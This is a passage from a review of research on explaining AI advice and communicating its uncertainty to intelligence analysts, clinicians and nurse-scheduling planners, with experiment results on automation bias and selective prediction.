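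Hughes and colleagues propose a simpler method, in which analysts would reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would influence both the yardstick term and the analytical confidence. This would spare busy readers technical detail, but accuracy and consistency describe the model's past performance and may not reveal that the current case is unusual. The same doubt could also count twice. An analyst might lower "highly likely" to "likely" because the model is unreliable, then give low confidence for the same reason, and a reader could discount the finding too much.

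### What analysts need from an explanation

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes explanation as a way for people and machines to establish common ground, which requires agreeing on which features matter and why. Features can be relevant at three levels: a *cluster* of features that usually occur together, a *belief* about why they do, and a *policy* that justifies the belief and connects it to action.

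If a model flags a shipment because of its route, weight and new customer, a SHAP chart can show how much each feature contributed. The analyst still has to supply the background belief, perhaps that smugglers often set up new companies, and the policy of searching such shipments. This may be why the officials trusted AI more to detect events than to explain them. CREST also recommends that explanations suit their audience, involve the listener and, where necessary, help with future actions. These sensible principles come from a conceptual framework, not from a test of whether analysts make better decisions.

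Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, reviewed research on uncertainty and trust for the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. One experiment in their review compared words and visual displays as ways to express probability. Intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences in the words, but were inconsistent with every format. A standard vocabulary therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will interpret it the same way.

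Dreslin and Baweja also conclude that people benefit most from uncertainty information when it comes with a clear explanation of why the system is uncertain. They cite Tomsett and colleagues for this, who reported no experiment, so the review adds little evidence for combining the two aids. They proposed interviewing analysts at four national laboratories about how they use uncertainty and interpret examples of AI output, but had not begun the interviews when they published the review.

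### Clinicians and a biased model

Tomsett and colleagues argued that an expert could spot a model's mistake by seeing that the model had relied on the wrong thing. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea on 457 hospital clinicians in an experiment published in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine *vignettes*, or written cases, about patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each present. The first two vignettes came without AI advice, and six of the others came with it.

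The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that gave advice. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. A researcher described another case in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), in which the model associated being overweight with heart failure and the heatmap highlighted body fat.

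Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians were slightly more accurate with heatmaps, by 1.5 percentage points for the standard model and 2.2 for the biased one. The difference for the biased model should have been much larger if the heatmaps had exposed its bias. The researchers had made the flaws as obvious as they could and were surprised that so few clinicians seemed to act on them.

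This is strong evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard, which matters because American regulators have asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. It doesn't rule out every kind of explanation. To benefit from these heatmaps, a clinician had to understand that the colours showed the basis for the prediction, notice that they were in the wrong place, and reject the advice. Some clinicians may also have thought age was a reasonable clue, since pneumonia is more common in old people. Heatmaps worked much better for the factory workers in the previous experiments, who could compare each circuit board with a faultless one.

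Other medical studies suggest that explanations add little to a prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

If clinicians can't recognise bad advice, the system could withhold it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and a similar set of patients. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For some clinicians, the AI replaced its doubtful predictions with a message that it "defers to you".

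The researchers already knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones to make the system more realistic, so that about one in nine of the withheld predictions was correct. The figures below cover only the predictions selected in this way:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
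| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The first two columns show that wrong advice harmed clinicians' decisions about as much as it did in the 2023 experiment. Withholding the wrong advice prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment, which may be the worse mistake in these patients.

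When the AI gave no prediction, clinicians may have assumed that the condition was absent. They had all ticked a box to confirm that the AI might or might not have judged it present, so a one-off instruction wasn't enough. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 points among the others. However, the experienced group also had more physicians and older people, and the researchers didn't test whether the gap between the two increases could be due to chance.

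The experiment didn't include explanations, so it doesn't show whether giving a reason for withholding advice would have helped. A real system would also have to choose what to withhold based on its own uncertainty estimates, without knowing the correct answers. It would still give some wrong advice, particularly when the model was confident.

### Planners and uncertain forecasts

Hospital ward managers plan nurses' shifts weeks ahead, without knowing how many patients will need care or how many staff will be ill. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that forecasts both. They tested it with 16 staff at one hospital, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers.

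Every participant used three versions of the forecast display. The first showed each forecast as a line, the second added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, and the third also showed how earlier forecasts had compared with what happened. Participants answered questions such as which days needed a change to the plan and which had the lowest demand for care. A score of 1 means a participant named all the right days and no wrong ones.

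| Display | Average score on the shared questions | Confidence in decisions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0.81 | 5.00 |
| Forecast and band | 0.79 | 3.94 |
| Forecast, band and past performance | 0.80 | 4.44 |

Adding the band lowered confidence by about a point (p = 0.006) but hardly changed performance. More confident people didn't perform significantly better. The third version may have restored some confidence, but that difference could be due to chance, or to practice, since everyone saw that version last.

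Participants often misread the band. When asked which days were most or least uncertain, many looked at its highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading an explanation. With the second version, participants averaged only 0.31 and 0.38 on these questions. Some who understood the band still didn't know what to do about it, though one planner suggested scheduling spare staff when absences were hard to predict.

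The loss of confidence was justified only if people had been too confident before. A single line can make a forecast for next month look more certain than it is, so some loss could be justified. But confidence should then fall most on the days with the widest bands. People who confuse a band's height with its width can't reliably make that adjustment, so much of the loss in this study probably came from confusion.

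The study is inconclusive because participants rated their confidence only once per display and nobody compared their plans with what later happened on a ward. The researchers also drew the uncertainty bands by hand to suit the questions, so the bands didn't measure the model's real uncertainty. A better test would be to ask planners how many spare nurses they want each day, then count the shifts that end up with too few or too many. Healthcare professionals in Jaki and colleagues' experiment did benefit from uncertainty information, so this study's result may reflect its particular bands more than the effect of showing uncertainty in general.

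The prototype also suggested changes to the shift plan, with or without short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants accepted about 4.5 of the 6 suggestions either way, and were equally confident. Eye tracking showed that when reasons were given, they spent more of their time looking at the advice and less looking at the plan (65% instead of 73%). Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people and replaced some of their checking. That would be worrying if the advice was wrong, but the study didn't measure how good the suggestions were.

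### Interviews, vignettes and prototypes

Interviews can reveal needs that an accuracy score would miss. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, which covers a working system for sorting chest X-rays, doctors liked being able to send patients with normal results home sooner. They were more reluctant to act on "abnormal" results because the system flagged too many X-rays as abnormal, and some preferred to wait for a radiologist. But what people say about an aid may not match its effect on them. Most participants in the nurse-scheduling study who engaged with the explanations found them useful, but the explanations didn't change how much advice they accepted.

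Vignettes are better for measuring effects, because researchers know the right answers and can assign the advice at random. Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong, and that rate may be far from the rate in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers were right only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was correct. Wrong suggestions can therefore mislead experts badly, but the experiment can't be used to estimate how often a particular hospital's system would do so.

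Some errors that look like over-reliance on AI are mistakes people would have made without it. In the simulated consultations in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases if they saw it and 40.4% if it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Without the hidden condition, researchers would have attributed all of the matching errors to the AI.

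Testing a prototype can show whether people understand a display and where they look, as the nurse-scheduling study did. Such tests are a good way to find a misleading band before a hospital installs the system. The study had 16 participants and used partly invented data, so it can't show how the finished system would affect staffing or patients.
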